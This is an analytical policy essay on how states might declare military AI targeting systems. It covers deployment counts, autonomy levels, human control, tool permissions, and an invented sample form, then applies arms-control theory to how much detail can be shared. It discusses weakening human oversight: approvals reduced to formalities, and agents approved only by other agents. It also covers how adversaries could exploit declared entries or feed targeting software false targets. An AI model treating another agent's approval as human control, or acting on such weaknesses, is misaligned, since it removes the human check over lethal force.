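
| Measure | Armoured vehicle that drives itself | Program that ranks artillery targets |
|---|---|---|
| Budgets | A purchase that can have its own line | May disappear into spending on computers and cloud services |
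| Incident reports | The vehicle crosses a border, and the neighbours see it | A shell hits the wrong building, and it looks like ordinary human error |
| Demonstrations | Visitors watch it cross a field | Visitors watch a list appear on a screen |
| Doctrine | How units will use the vehicle | Whether officers must check each target before firing |

Budgets reveal the least about AI deployment. When staff build a new agent on a platform the military already pays for, as they do on the Pentagon's GenAI.mil, the budget may show no new purchase.

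Incident reports depend on somebody noticing that AI was involved. A drone in the wrong country is easy to notice, but when software recommends a bad target and an officer approves it, the state using it may never trace the mistake to the software, and its rival sees only an explosion. Miotto's shared record would also have no good place for the false AI-generated intelligence report that reportedly almost led to war in spring 2026. The field for the type of weapon would be blank, and neither of his examples of what can go wrong fits a fabricated report. The format could be changed to include which decision the AI's output influenced, though few governments would want to disclose that.

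Demonstrations have a problem with timing as well as with appearance. The Vienna Document requires one when a state deploys a new *type* of weapon, which for tanks happens every decade or so. An update to the targeting program might change its behaviour more than a new turret changes a tank, and updates could arrive every month. Counting every update as a new type could therefore require monthly demonstrations, while counting none would mean that a single demonstration had to cover years of changes.

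Only the exchange of doctrine carries over to AI largely unchanged, since militaries write doctrine down anyway and it doesn't depend on hardware. The OSCE's cyber measures support this, because governments agreed to exchange information about their doctrines even though cyber forces mostly use ordinary computers. Miotto's strongest precedent therefore supports describing how people use software, so his turn to hardware looks less necessary than he suggests.

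He could fairly reply that a rival might spot a new vehicle by satellite but can't check a doctrine that way. Armies also ignore their own rules under pressure, especially when checking a target takes ten minutes and the target is moving. But declaring a false doctrine carries a risk that a false budget line does not, because the army has to teach thousands of soldiers the real doctrine, and any of them might talk. If it told a rival that an officer confirms every target from a second source, while training its gunners to fire straight from the list, it would be relying on every gunner to keep the secret.

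## Choosing what to declare about autonomy, human control and tools

Governments have to agree on what counts as one item before they can declare their military AI systems. New START's negotiators could start from the missile, a single object that is built in a factory and can be marked with a number. An AI system that finds targets for artillery is harder to count because it may combine several models, run on servers in dozens of trucks and serve thousands of officers under one contract.

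Published lists of military AI mix programs, weapons and fleets. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) lists 26 systems, with one line each for Project Maven, an American targeting program; the Lancet, an exploding drone that Russia has used widely in Ukraine; and Ghost Fleet, a group of uncrewed American ships. This works for a survey of what exists, but a rival could not add up the lines to find out how much AI an army uses.

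### What counts as one deployment

The army of an imaginary country, State A, has a targeting-support system in 60 brigade command posts. At each post, one model picks out vehicles in drone video, and another reads intercepted radio messages and ranks the possible targets. An officer approves or rejects each target. If the officer approves a target, the software sends a fire order to an artillery battery, where the crew loads and fires the gun.

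State A could honestly give at least five different counts of these AI deployments. All the figures in the table are invented.

| What State A counts | How it gets the number | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Models | One for video and one for messages | 2 |
| Software licences | One contract, covering 3,000 users | 1 |
| Vehicles | Four trucks with servers at each command post | 240 |
| Command posts | One for each brigade | 60 |
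| Tasks | Finding targets, ranking them and sending fire orders, at each post | 180 |

Models are few and have names and version numbers, and some military offices already have to keep track of them. Under Pentagon guidance that took effect in September 2026, teams that use AI to write or test software must record which models and versions they used, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. But copying a model costs almost nothing, so if State A extended its system from 60 brigades to 600, its total number of models would still be two.

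The supplier also has a record of each licence, so somebody outside the army could confirm the number. But openly available models need no contract with a supplier, and a single licence may cover both a clerk and a targeting officer.

Vehicles are the closest equivalent to missiles, and they are a sensible unit to count for armed drones. Counting State A's trucks is less helpful because they look the same with or without the software. If the army moved its servers from the trucks to a data centre, the total would fall from 240 to zero, even though officers would still be approving targets as before.

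A rival probably cares most about the task. Civilian agencies already manage AI by task. MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits* describes how officials at the US Department of Homeland Security approve individual "use cases" and retire those that break the rules. But a state can change its count by dividing or merging tasks. State A, for example, could call its whole process "fire support" and report 60 tasks instead of 180.

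People receive the software's output and act on it at the command posts. Each post belongs to a brigade, and states already name their brigades and give their locations in the Vienna Document's annual exchange. Moving the servers would leave the total at 60, because the officers would still be at their posts. State A could reduce the total by sending every brigade's targets through one national headquarters, but that would change who controls the system, and neighbouring states would want to know about it.

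The best choice is probably a combination that defines one deployment as one AI system set up for one task from an agreed list at one command post. State A would then have 60 deployments. A post that directs 500 drones would count the same as a post that directs five, so negotiators would need a separate count of vehicles for systems that direct them. New START similarly counted missiles and warheads separately.

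They would also have to decide which tasks belong on the list. Marijan (2025), in *Through a Glass, Darkly*, points out that armed forces use AI for tasks ranging from recruitment and equipment maintenance to surveillance and targeting, and that these uses call for different kinds of openness. For example, software that sorts job applications has to be fair to the applicants, but foreign militaries have no reason to ask about it.

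Simmons-Edler and colleagues propose two conditions for closer oversight, which could also limit which systems states declare. The system must depend on modern AI methods that bring their own risks, such as failing in unfamiliar terrain, and the AI must contribute to decisions or advice about lethal force. State A's system meets both conditions, and so would the Israeli program Lavender, which has no vehicle or weapon of its own. An unarmed drone that strays across a border would not meet them but could easily start a crisis, so negotiators would also have to include systems that move near a rival's forces or territory.

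### Three Pentagon categories and five roles for a user

The best-known official scale of autonomy is in Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It has three categories:

- A *semi-autonomous* weapon engages only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.
- An *autonomous* weapon, once somebody activates it, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator.
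- An *operator-supervised* weapon is an autonomous weapon whose operator can step in and end an attack "before unacceptable levels of damage occur".

Whether a weapon is autonomous under the directive depends on who selects the target. In June 2025, Ukrainian quadcopters struck airfields deep inside Russia. According to Just Security, they could correct their course after losing the radio signal, but operators had chosen the final targets on their screens. Ukrainian intelligence reports that Russia's V2U drone can find, choose and attack a target by itself. Both are small exploding aircraft that can keep flying without a radio link, but only the V2U would count as autonomous.

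These categories may soon change. On 5 June 2026, a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that, according to *Defining Autonomy* from CSIS, a Washington research institute. Small Wars Journal (2026) summarises the purpose as making sure that autonomous weapons respect the chain of command. A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary, raising concerns about a revision that would limit commanders' and operators' ability to exercise human judgment. The deadline passed at the start of September, and the Pentagon had not published a new version by the end of that month, according to the Russian-language outlet RTVI, citing the Washington Post.

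An international form should therefore define its own terms. If State A's neighbours used the Pentagon's definition of "semi-autonomous", an official in Washington could change the meaning of their entries every year without consulting them.

In 2025, Feng and colleagues proposed five levels for ordinary AI agents. The levels describe the user's role, from operator to observer, and most of them concern how people and software share planning. The Pentagon's categories do not distinguish between two of these roles, collaborator and consultant. They also leave out software that only gives advice, because the directive covers only weapon systems and excludes cyber tools and unarmed vehicles. The agent scale is therefore more detailed than the Pentagon's for software with little freedom, but less detailed for software with a lot.

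A declaration needs both ends. The table has four levels and the closest equivalents on the two scales, though the matches are rough.

| Level | What the software does | Pentagon category | User's role in Feng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advises | Gives information or a recommendation, and a person carries out any action | None | Operator |
| Acts after approval | Prepares an action and waits until a person agrees to it | Semi-autonomous | Approver |
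| Acts unless stopped | Goes ahead while a person watches and can intervene | Operator-supervised | Observer |
| Acts unsupervised within bounds | Goes ahead inside limits of place, time or target, with nobody watching each action | Autonomous | None |

The boundary between acting after approval and acting unless stopped matters most, because it determines what happens when the person does nothing. If the officer is asleep, dead or cut off, software that needs approval will not carry out the strike, but software that acts unless stopped will.

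American doctrine may be moving towards that boundary. Sputnik's *媒体：五角大楼允许AI在未来军事目标选择中发挥更大作用* (2026) relays Western reports about internal Pentagon documents. It says that humans initiate actions under the current rules, but that the revised targeting doctrine allows for a later move to AI initiating them under human control. Because Sputnik is a Russian state outlet, the article is weak evidence of what the doctrine contains. It appeared in Sputnik's Chinese-language edition, so it is better evidence that Chinese readers are already hearing about the distinction.

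"Acts after approval" also needs a rule about how much one approval can cover. The directive allows an operator to select a *specific target group*, such as one particular formation of enemy tanks, but not a general class, such as every tank of a certain model. Just Security gives the hypothetical example of a drone swarm that a brigade launches at a tank formation spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered for cover. If the drones search for them one by one, it is unclear whether they are still attacking the group that the commander approved or choosing targets for themselves. A declaration could define approval as a person's agreement to an identified target, or to a listed group that the software may not add to. People would still disagree about the scattered tanks, since a drone that finds a tank behind a barn cannot confirm that it belonged to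 the formation.

Declaring even just a system's category would be a new disclosure for some governments. After Directive 3000.09 was updated in 2023, Pentagon officials repeatedly declined to say which weapons had gone through the review it requires, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023).

### Who starts it, who watches and who can stop it

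An autonomy level records whether a person has to act, but not which person or how much that person can do. Those details belong to the human-control arrangement, which has four parts.

Human control has four parts: who *authorises* the system, who *supervises* it, who can *stop* it, and how much *time* that person has to do so. In State A, the theatre commander, who is responsible for the whole front, authorises the system by deciding that a unit may use it in a certain area or operation. At each post, the officer who goes through the targets supervises the system by watching what it does.

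These jobs are easy to confuse because the same person often does several of them. But someone may be able to do one and not another. A supervisor who sees a mistake may have to phone a superior for permission to switch the system off. An operator with a stop button may be watching twelve screens and miss the mistake.

The last moment at which a person can stop an attack depends on the weapon. Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026) reports that many drones in the war between Russia and Ukraine have AI that takes control for the last 500 metres of the approach. At 100 kilometres an hour, a drone covers that distance in 18 seconds. If the operator has lost the link, he cannot call off the attack when a child walks into view, even though he chose the target. State A's officers can stop their system only until the gun fires, because nobody can recall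 a shell.

News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that the person who activates a weapon that acts unsupervised may not know which target it will strike, or when and where. Whoever authorises the weapon approves only the limits within which it acts, and may never have a chance to stop a particular strike.

Approval can also become a formality even when every rule remains in force. *Trust by Design?* (Marijan, 2025) discusses reports that some operators of Israeli targeting software spent about 20 seconds on each target in Gaza, often only to confirm that it was a man. Israel has not disclosed its procedures, so outsiders don't know how typical this was. On a form that covered only approval, the correct answer would still be "yes", because an operator working this way does approve every strike.

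This can happen without anyone intending it. On the first day of the war with Iran, the American military used Anthropic's chatbot to help identify almost 1,000 targets, according to RTVI's account of a Washington Post report. The report does not cover how long people spent checking them. At ten minutes each, checking 1,000 targets would take about 167 hours, or a full day for seven officers working around the clock. At 20 seconds each, one officer could finish in under six hours. If an army buys software to find more targets but does not add officers to check them, the officers have less time for each target, whatever the army's doctrine requires.

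Even with ample time, an officer who sees only the software's own summary has no independent reason to reject a target. If his superiors question every refusal but never an approval, he will learn to approve. An army could measure the effect by planting false targets in an exercise and counting how many the officers reject. Without such a test, State A may not know whether its own entry is meaningful.

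Marijan suggests that armed forces assess how AI affects the people who use it, including their workload, who does which task, and who has explicit authority to intervene or abort. Such an assessment would be useful inside a defence ministry, but most of it is too detailed to share with a rival. The exact time available for approval is particularly sensitive because an enemy could exploit it.

Governments are unlikely to agree soon to require human approval of targets. In September 2026, American and Russian negotiators had a draft UN text changed so that it no longer required a person to verify targets selected by AI, according to UNN's *The United States and Russia have relaxed rules for combat AI*, which also relays reporting by the Washington Post. A declaration would demand less of governments, because a state would only report whether a person approves targets and could keep using systems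 where nobody does.

The sample form below keeps two of the four parts, the authority to start and the authority to stop. Each has four possible holders: national leadership, theatre command, unit command and operator. The state enters the *lowest* level that may start or stop the system without asking a superior, so that it doesn't just name its national leadership every time. A single reckless captain can begin using the system if the entry for starting is "operator", but should not be able to if it is "theatre command".

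### Sorting tools by what they can change

Engineers, standards bodies and governments have sorted the tools and uses of AI in different ways. The most detailed approach is to list every function. The drone server that Ramos Silva and Burke built offers 98 functions. A list like that suits a programmer, but two armies' lists would have little in common and would be useful to an enemy.

The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting AI models to tools, has used broader labels since 2025. A developer can mark a tool as read-only, as destructive, as safe to repeat, or as reaching outside systems. These labels describe effects, so they can apply to both a calendar and a drone. They are too broad to be useful to a rival, since deleting a file and firing a missile are both destructive. Developers also label their own tools, and the standard warns against trusting labels from an unknown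 source.

Governments tend to classify AI uses by their consequences. MeriTalk reports that American homeland security policy requires human oversight for "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on areas such as civil rights, safety or critical infrastructure. The policy treats translation and transcription as support tasks. The weakness of this approach is that a translation tool becomes important if an officer relies on it to decide whether an intercepted message is an order to attack.

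For a declaration, the most useful question is what the system can change outside itself. Six yes-or-no categories cover most of the answers.

- **Reads sensors and data.** The system receives drone video, radar, intercepted messages or military databases. Almost every system will have a "yes" here, so the entry is mainly useful when it is "no".
- **Sends orders.** It can pass an instruction to soldiers or to another machine without a person retyping it.
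- **Runs or changes code.** It can execute programs or alter software, including its own.
- **Acts on outside networks.** It can do things on computers that its owner does not control.
- **Moves equipment.** It can steer a vehicle, an aircraft or a ship, armed or not.
- **Releases weapons.** It can fire, drop or detonate something without a person carrying out the final step.

Code has its own category because a system that can write and run programs may be able to give itself other tools. The Pentagon's September guidance for its own offices requires developers to treat AI-generated code as unverified, and requires a person to review and approve any AI-generated change to safety-critical or security-critical functions, according to MeriTalk.

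The list includes outside networks and unarmed vehicles because Directive 3000.09 leaves them out. An agent that breaks into a foreign hospital's computers could start a crisis, and so could an unarmed surveillance drone over a disputed island.

"Can" also needs a definition. Most drones could release a weapon if somebody fitted one and rewrote the software. A workable rule is to enter "yes" if the system can perform the action without anybody adding software, equipment or a connection, even if a menu setting currently prevents it.

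### A sample form

The form below is an invented illustration. No government has proposed it. State A has filled it in for its targeting-support system.

| Field | Possible entries | State A's entry |
|---|---|---|
| Task | One from an agreed list | Targeting support for artillery |
| Number of deployments | A number | 60 |
| Autonomy level | Advises; acts after approval; acts unless stopped; acts unsupervised within bounds | Acts after approval |
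| Authority to start | National leadership; theatre command; unit command; operator | Theatre command |
| Authority to stop | National leadership; theatre command; unit command; operator | Operator |
| Reads sensors and data | Yes or no | Yes |
| Sends orders | Yes or no | Yes |
| Runs or changes code | Yes or no | No |
| Acts on outside networks | Yes or no | No |
| Moves equipment | Yes or no | No |
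| Releases weapons | Yes or no | No |

The entry for autonomy is "acts after approval" because the software sends the fire order itself once the officer agrees. If it only printed a list and the officer phoned the battery, the entry would be "advises", and "sends orders" would change to "no". The entry for "releases weapons" is "no" because a crew fires the guns. If automated guns fired as soon as the order arrived, that entry would be "yes", even if State A had not changed the targeting software.

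Leaving aside the task and the number of deployments, the form allows 4 × 4 × 4 × 64, or 4,096, different descriptions of a system. Some are contradictory, such as a system that only advises but also releases weapons. A recipient who saw that combination could ask for a correction, much as New START's totals helped each side catch mistakes in the other's arithmetic.

State A's official in the capital would need information from others to complete the form. The supplier knows what the software can do, the theatre headquarters knows who may switch it on, and only the brigades know whether their officers have started approving targets in batches. If one brigade has connected the system to a new drone, the entry for all 60 may already be wrong.

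### Where honest states would answer differently

#### Systems with more than one mode

Suppose eight of State A's 60 posts are within range of enemy artillery. Their officers are allowed to use a faster setting when shells are coming in. In that setting, the software sends a fire order after 15 seconds unless an officer cancels it. The other 52 posts have the same software, but their orders forbid the faster setting.

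State A could truthfully declare its 60 deployments in three ways. It could declare all 60 as "acts after approval", because they work that way on nearly every day of the year. It could declare 52 that way and eight as "acts unless stopped", based on what each post has permission to do. Or it could declare all 60 as "acts unless stopped", because every copy of the software is capable of it. Depending on the choice, a neighbour would read that State A has none, eight or 60 deployments in which a fire order can go out while an officer hesitates.

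Simmons-Edler and colleagues argue that this kind of switching undermines labels such as "human-in-the-loop", since an exploding drone may wait for a person on one mission and act alone on the next. The Pentagon's directive classifies a weapon by the most autonomous mode that its designers or users intend. A weapon with both modes therefore can't avoid the review for autonomous weapons as "semi-autonomous", and must go through it unless it qualifies for an exception such as local defence against incoming attacks.

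A declaration could follow a similar rule by recording the most autonomous setting that each unit has permission to use. State A would then report 52 posts without permission to use the more autonomous setting and eight with it. This is better than recording the usual setting, because a unit will stop using its usual setting in a crisis. The declaration would still depend on orders that outsiders cannot see, and the 52 posts could switch as soon as they received permission.

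#### Chains of agents

State A's system might consist of three agents. The first searches the video, the second ranks what the first finds, and the third prepares the fire order from the ranked list. The officer approves only the order. An official who counted each agent separately would report 180 deployments, of which 120 act unsupervised because nobody checks the searching or the ranking, while one who counted the three agents as a single system would report 60 that act after approval.

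The second agent has a great deal of influence. If it ranks a school bus first and an ammunition truck last, the officer may never see the truck. Yet its own list of tools would look harmless, because it only reads data and writes text.

CSIS argues for treating the whole *kill chain*, the steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. That would prevent a state from hiding a dangerous system behind a series of harmless parts. But it is unclear where the chain ends, because a modern army connects nearly everything to everything else. One answer is to follow the chain until a person has to act before anything more can happen. State A's chain has such a point at the officer's screen and another at the gun, so the entry would run from the drone video to the fire order and include every tool any of the three agents can use.

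Only approval by a person should count, because an AI agent's approver may be another agent. If the supplier's manual mentions an "approver" without saying whether it is a person, an official could in good faith declare that a system "acts after approval" when only another agent approves its actions.

Some agents do not have a stable chain. Just Security describes Scale AI's concept of "agentic warfare", in which software would plan, test and carry out multi-step actions, and says it is unclear where this would fit in the Pentagon's categories. If an agent chooses its own helpers for each job, its chain may have three links one day and nine the next. The state could still declare the limits that apply to the agent and all its helpers, such as which tools they can reach and which actions always need a person.

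#### Settings that change in wartime

State A's orders might also allow the theatre commander to switch all 60 posts to the faster setting on the day a war begins. Under the rule for mixed modes, State A would still declare "acts after approval" in peacetime, because 52 of the posts do not yet have permission. Another country with the same software and the same plan might declare the wartime level because that is what worries its neighbours. Readers would conclude that the second country was less careful, although it had only disclosed more.

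Officials like to keep this kind of flexibility even in peacetime. The Department of Homeland Security's revised policy lets the department's chief AI officer waive any of its requirements, including bans on certain uses, as long as the exception is consistent with the law and government-wide rules, MeriTalk reports. The officer must document the reasons. Because of these waivers, the list of banned uses alone is a poor guide to what the department might do.

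The form could also include a field for the highest autonomy level that existing orders allow in war. Engineers can already describe the technical side of this with a *state transition matrix*, defined in the Pentagon's directive, which sets out how a system can move from one operating state to another. A government would find this field much harder to fill in than the others, because the answer comes close to being part of a war plan. Without it, the form describes the army only in peacetime, and its entries stay accurate only as long as the state keeps updating them.

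## Choosing a level of detail that does not help an attacker

Once State A has filled in its form, it has to decide how much to show a rival. It could send the entries for each brigade, send only national totals, or withhold some entries. Arms control negotiators face the same choice, because a state has to show that it is keeping to a limit without revealing information that would help an enemy defeat it.

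*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that this transparency-security trade-off is the main obstacle to arms agreements. Governments spent about $2.7 trillion on their armed forces in 2016, and rivals could often save money by agreeing to build less. The usual explanation for why they don't is that each fears the other will cheat in secret. Coe and Vaynman find this incomplete because it doesn't explain why states refuse the inspections that could remove that fear.

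### A minimum and a maximum for openness

Their model has two states in a dispute. One may build new arms in secret, and the other watches. In each round, the watching state either takes costly action, such as an attack or an arms build-up of its own, or offers a settlement. The arming state decides whether to allow monitoring, whether to accept the offer, and whether to start a secret programme. Monitoring makes the watching state more likely to detect the programme, but it also improves that state's prospects in a war, because its inspectors may have seen things they were not sent to look for.

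An agreement needs a minimum chance of detection, which Coe and Vaynman call the transparency requirement. In an invented example that ignores their model's discount for future gains, a secret programme costs 2 units and has a 20 per cent chance of succeeding before the next round. If success is worth 40 units more to the cheater than being punished, the expected gain from cheating is 20 per cent of 40, minus the cost of 2, which is 6 units.

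The watching state can offer a reward for good behaviour worth at most 10 units. It withdraws the reward if the programme succeeds, since the new arms are then obvious, or if it detects a failed attempt. If it has a 50 per cent chance of detecting a failed attempt, the cheater loses the reward 60 per cent of the time, an expected loss of 6 units, and cheating is no longer worthwhile. If success were worth 50 units instead of 40, the chance of detection would have to be 75 per cent to deter cheating.

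The security requirement also sets a maximum. If monitoring reveals so much that the watching state would gain more by attacking than by keeping the agreement, the arming state will refuse it. Suppose monitoring becomes that dangerous once it can detect 40 per cent of secret programmes, but the agreement requires at least 50 per cent. Then no level of openness will work. If negotiators devise inspections that raise the safe maximum to 70 per cent, any level between 50 and 70 per cent will work. If satellites and spies can reach the minimum alone, the arming state doesn't have to open up at all.

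In Coe and Vaynman's model, the two states could always reach an agreement if monitoring revealed only arming, however tempting it was to cheat. Agreements fail in the model because inspectors would also see other secrets.

### Palaces, battleships and a missile factory

Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, yet it obstructed the most intrusive inspections. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on research by Gregory Koblentz, attribute this to Iraq's Special Security Office, which both hid the weapons programmes and guarded Saddam Hussein, whom the United States was trying to overthrow. The CIA had already placed people in inspection teams. A search thorough enough to prove that there were no weapons would also have shown how to reach Saddam. Senior American officials took the refusals as evidence that he was hiding something, but he was hiding his security arrangements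 rather than weapons.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships but not armies or air forces. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, so spies could count them. Limits on land and air forces would have required inspectors, and the British Admiralty objected that some of its stocks of war material had fallen to "a dangerously low level", which it thought acceptable only while other countries didn't know. Disclosure can also do damage when the reader is a friend. British ministers worried that France, if it learned of such shortages, might stop believing Britain's promise to protect it from Germany.

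The treaty on intermediate-range missiles shows how negotiators can ease the trade-off. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections at any time and in any place, then realised it could not accept its own proposal. The final treaty allowed intrusive inspections at a single missile factory on each side, and the Americans devised a sensor that could identify a banned missile without revealing details of permitted ones. Soviet leaders had concluded that their generals objected to inspections more to hide incompetence than to protect military power. Officials who call an AI declaration too dangerous to send may likewise be protecting themselves from embarrassment.

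These arms races account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries, but that figure doesn't show how much of the spending the trade-off caused.

Other scholars put politics first. Trachtenberg's *Why Arms Control Must Fail* (2025) argues that no meaningful agreement is possible because China and Russia want to overturn the order that the United States wants to preserve. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues more mildly that both sides must be open to a deal before they face the problem of sharing proof safely. Vaynman has since turned to domestic politics in *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), which argues that uncertainty after a change of leader or social unrest can make rivals willing to sign.

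The end of New START supports these critics. Russia accepted the treaty's inspections until the pandemic paused them in 2020. It refused to resume them in 2022, after relations had collapsed over Ukraine, even though the inspections had not become any more revealing. Safe procedures are probably necessary for an exchange about AI, but they won't persuade an unwilling government to take part.

### Software that looks the same in both uses

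The trade-off is worse for some technologies than for others. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe attribute this to *distinguishability*, how easily an outsider can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and *integration*, how widely armed forces and the economy use it. Inspectors have to look more closely at a technology that is hard to distinguish, and if it is also highly integrated, they see more unrelated military and economic activity.

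States can usually cope with either of these problems alone. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also do so for bombs, but nuclear plants are isolated from most other activity, so inspectors learn little about the rest of the country's forces. Shipyards are full of other secrets, but a battleship is easy to recognise from outside. Vaynman and Volpe expect almost no agreements on technologies that are both hard to distinguish and highly integrated, a combination they call the "dead zone".

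A technology can move between these groups. In 1964, talks on freezing missile numbers failed partly because Soviet space rockets and missiles shared boosters and launch sites. By the early 1970s, the missiles were in silos and were easy to tell apart from space rockets. Military and civilian drones became harder to tell apart after 2006, as cheap commercial models spread.

Vaynman and Volpe test their theory on 24 technologies over 29 periods and find strong support in 23 periods, moderate support in one and neutral results in five. However, they coded the cases themselves, and some of the successes were easy cases for the theory. For example, they count the absence of any treaty limiting motor vehicles as strong support, but governments may not have wanted one.

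They expect AI to fall in the dead zone. Any sign of a military purpose would be hidden in the code, and a state that revealed the code might expose many other systems that use it. They suggest regulating how states use such technologies instead of which ones they own, and accept that other states could then respond only after the damage was done.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that a state project to build a superintelligence, a system far better than people at nearly every mental task, would be easy to distinguish and separate from the rest of the economy. Even if they are right, this doesn't help with State A's targeting system, which runs on ordinary servers.

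A declaration avoids part of the problem because the state itself separates its military uses from its civilian ones, though the recipient still can't easily tell whether any military uses have been left out. Integration also remains a danger. If State A had to name its model on the form, an enemy that found a way to fool that model could try the same method on every other system built on it. The sample form covers tasks and permissions instead, which reveal much less about the rest of the army.

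### What an attacker could take from each field

War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* applies Coe and Vaynman's argument to checks on AI and recommends asking what else a state discloses when it lets others observe something. The table applies this question, in general terms, to each field on the form.

| Field | What a worried neighbour learns | What an attacker might infer |
|---|---|---|
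| Task | Which decisions the software affects | Which activity would suffer if the software failed |
| Number of deployments | How widely the army uses it | How much effort it would take to disrupt |
| Autonomy level | Whether each strike needs a person's decision | Whether the system depends on communications and on a person having time |
| Authority to start | How senior the decision is | Which headquarters the units have to wait for |
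| Authority to stop | Whether somebody close by can end a mistake | Whose absence would leave the system running |
| A tool marked "yes" | What the system can affect | Which connections are worth attacking |
| A tool marked "no" | What the system cannot do alone | A limit to plan around |

State A's entry, "acts after approval", reveals that an enemy could stop the fire orders by cutting off or overwhelming the officer. But most armies depend on radios, and a competent enemy would try to jam them anyway. The serious harm would come from details that aren't on the form, such as how many seconds the officer has to decide or which link carries the approval.

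At a higher autonomy level, where software fires unless somebody stops it, an enemy gains less by isolating the officer and more by feeding the software false targets.

Disclosing a system's limits can help an attacker even when it reassures a neighbour. If a system cannot change its own code, the neighbour knows that it won't give itself new abilities. But an attacker may infer that a trick that worked once will keep working until the supplier fixes the fault.

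The same entry may also reveal more about one state than another. Coe and Vaynman point out that inspections reveal little about a country whose press already reports on military affairs, and a great deal about one whose government controls the news. The Pentagon has published its policy on autonomous weapons, so rivals would learn less from an American entry that followed that policy than from a similar entry by a more secretive government.

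### How harmless entries combine

In their appendix, Coe and Vaynman quote a 1951 CIA estimate on a proposed count of American and Soviet forces. The analysts expected inspectors on both sides to pick up "collateral" information beyond the count, such as the state of the economy, the quality of weapons and how well crews maintained them. A written form prevents such accidental observation because nobody walks through the base, but a reader can still combine its entries with other information.

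Suppose State A declares that 52 of its 60 posts act after approval and eight act unless stopped, but doesn't name the eight. A rival knows the range of its own guns, and it knows where State A's brigades are from an exchange like the Vienna Document's. It guesses that the posts set to act unless stopped are those under threat from artillery. If the guess is right and 11 posts are within range, the number of possible combinations falls from about 2.6 billion to 165. If exactly eight are within range, the rival can identify them all.

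Updates can reveal more than the original declaration. If the total rises from eight to nine in the week that satellite images show one brigade moving towards the border, the rival can guess which brigade has received permission. Prompt reports of every change, like those under New START, would make the guess easier.

Before sending the draft, State A could give it to its own intelligence analysts with everything the rival probably knows, and ask them to work out what the draft leaves unsaid. An official who checks each field separately would miss both of these inferences.

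### Counting the information

The information in an entry can be measured in *bits*. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Excluding the task and the number of deployments, the sample form allows 4,096 (2¹²) different entries, so each entry contains up to 12 bits. Sixty separate entries contain up to 720 bits.

The total number of posts at each autonomy level contains far less information than a list of each post's level. Each way of dividing 60 posts among four levels can be represented as a row of 60 posts and three dividers. The dividers can take any three of the 63 positions in the row, so there are 63 × 62 × 61 ÷ 6, or 39,711, possible sets of totals. This is about 15.3 bits for the whole force.

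| What State A sends | Possible values | Bits, at most |
|---|---|---|
| A full entry for each of the 60 posts | 4,096 to the power of 60 | 720 |
| Only the autonomy level of each post | 4 to the power of 60 | 120 |
| A total for each autonomy level | 39,711 | 15.3 |
| A range for each level (none, 1–10, 11–30 or 31–60) | Fewer than 256 | 8 |

These are upper limits, because State A's posts all use the same software. After reading a few entries, the rival could predict most of the others, and it would learn nothing new from those it predicted correctly.

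Bits don't measure harm either. If State A published random four-digit serial numbers for the 240 trucks at its command posts, it would reveal about 3,200 bits, but an enemy could do very little with them. Whether the guns keep firing after an officer loses his connection is a single bit, but it would be more useful to an enemy planning an attack than all the serial numbers. Counting bits is useful for comparing more and less detailed versions of the same field, such as a list of posts and a total. To compare different fields, somebody has to consider what an enemy would do with the answers.

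### Ways to reveal less

Sending only *totals* keeps locations out of the declaration. A rival learns that eight posts use the faster setting but still has to work out where they are. The drawback is that the recipient can't check individual posts. If visitors found the faster setting in use at one post, they couldn't tell whether it was one of the eight or an undeclared ninth. New START avoided this problem by giving every missile its own number, but a numbered list of command posts would reveal the detail that totals leave out.

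*Ranges* also hide small changes. With the ranges in the table, State A would report "1–10" posts that act unless stopped, and its next update would not show that the brigade had moved to the border. The recipient would lose early warning of gradual growth. It would not see an increase from 11 posts to 30, but could mistake an increase from 10 to 11 for a large one. State A could also stay at 10 for years to avoid attention, much as an army can keep its exercises just below a notification threshold.

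*Delay* works for facts that go out of date. The list of posts that had permission last spring may be harmless by autumn, but a description of how officers approve targets will help an enemy for as long as the method stays in use. Delay also means that the recipient may not have the entry during a crisis, when it matters most. A state can reduce this problem by handing over a sealed declaration that the recipient opens later.

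A slower kind of delay starts with the least sensitive subjects and adds others as relations improve. In 1951, CIA analysts considered releasing information in phases. In 1959, the Soviet Union proposed at the United Nations that inspections become more intrusive as disarmament progressed, according to Coe and Vaynman. Under such a scheme, the recipient waits longest for the entries it most wants, and may never receive them if relations get worse.

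*Restricted readership* keeps the details from third countries and the public. Kristensen's *New START Data Exchange* reports that under the 1991 START treaty, the United States would release a detailed memorandum on each weapon and facility to anyone who asked. When New START's exchanges began, an American official told Kristensen that they were all classified and that the public might get only very general numbers. He worried that this secrecy would create mistrust among other nuclear states, which the United States and Russia hoped to bring into later talks.

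The recipient of a confidential declaration still gets every entry, but it can't show them to allies or outside experts, or cite them in public when it suspects a lie. The larger problem is that secrecy gives State A no protection from the recipient, which is the country most likely to attack it.

A neutral monitor could also protect State A from the recipient. Coe and Vaynman suggest an outside body that sees everything and reports only whether a state has complied. For AI, it might confirm that no more than eight posts use the faster setting. The recipient would learn only the verdict, and both sides would have to trust the monitor. The CIA's reported use of the UN inspectors in Iraq gives a government in State A's position good reason to hesitate.

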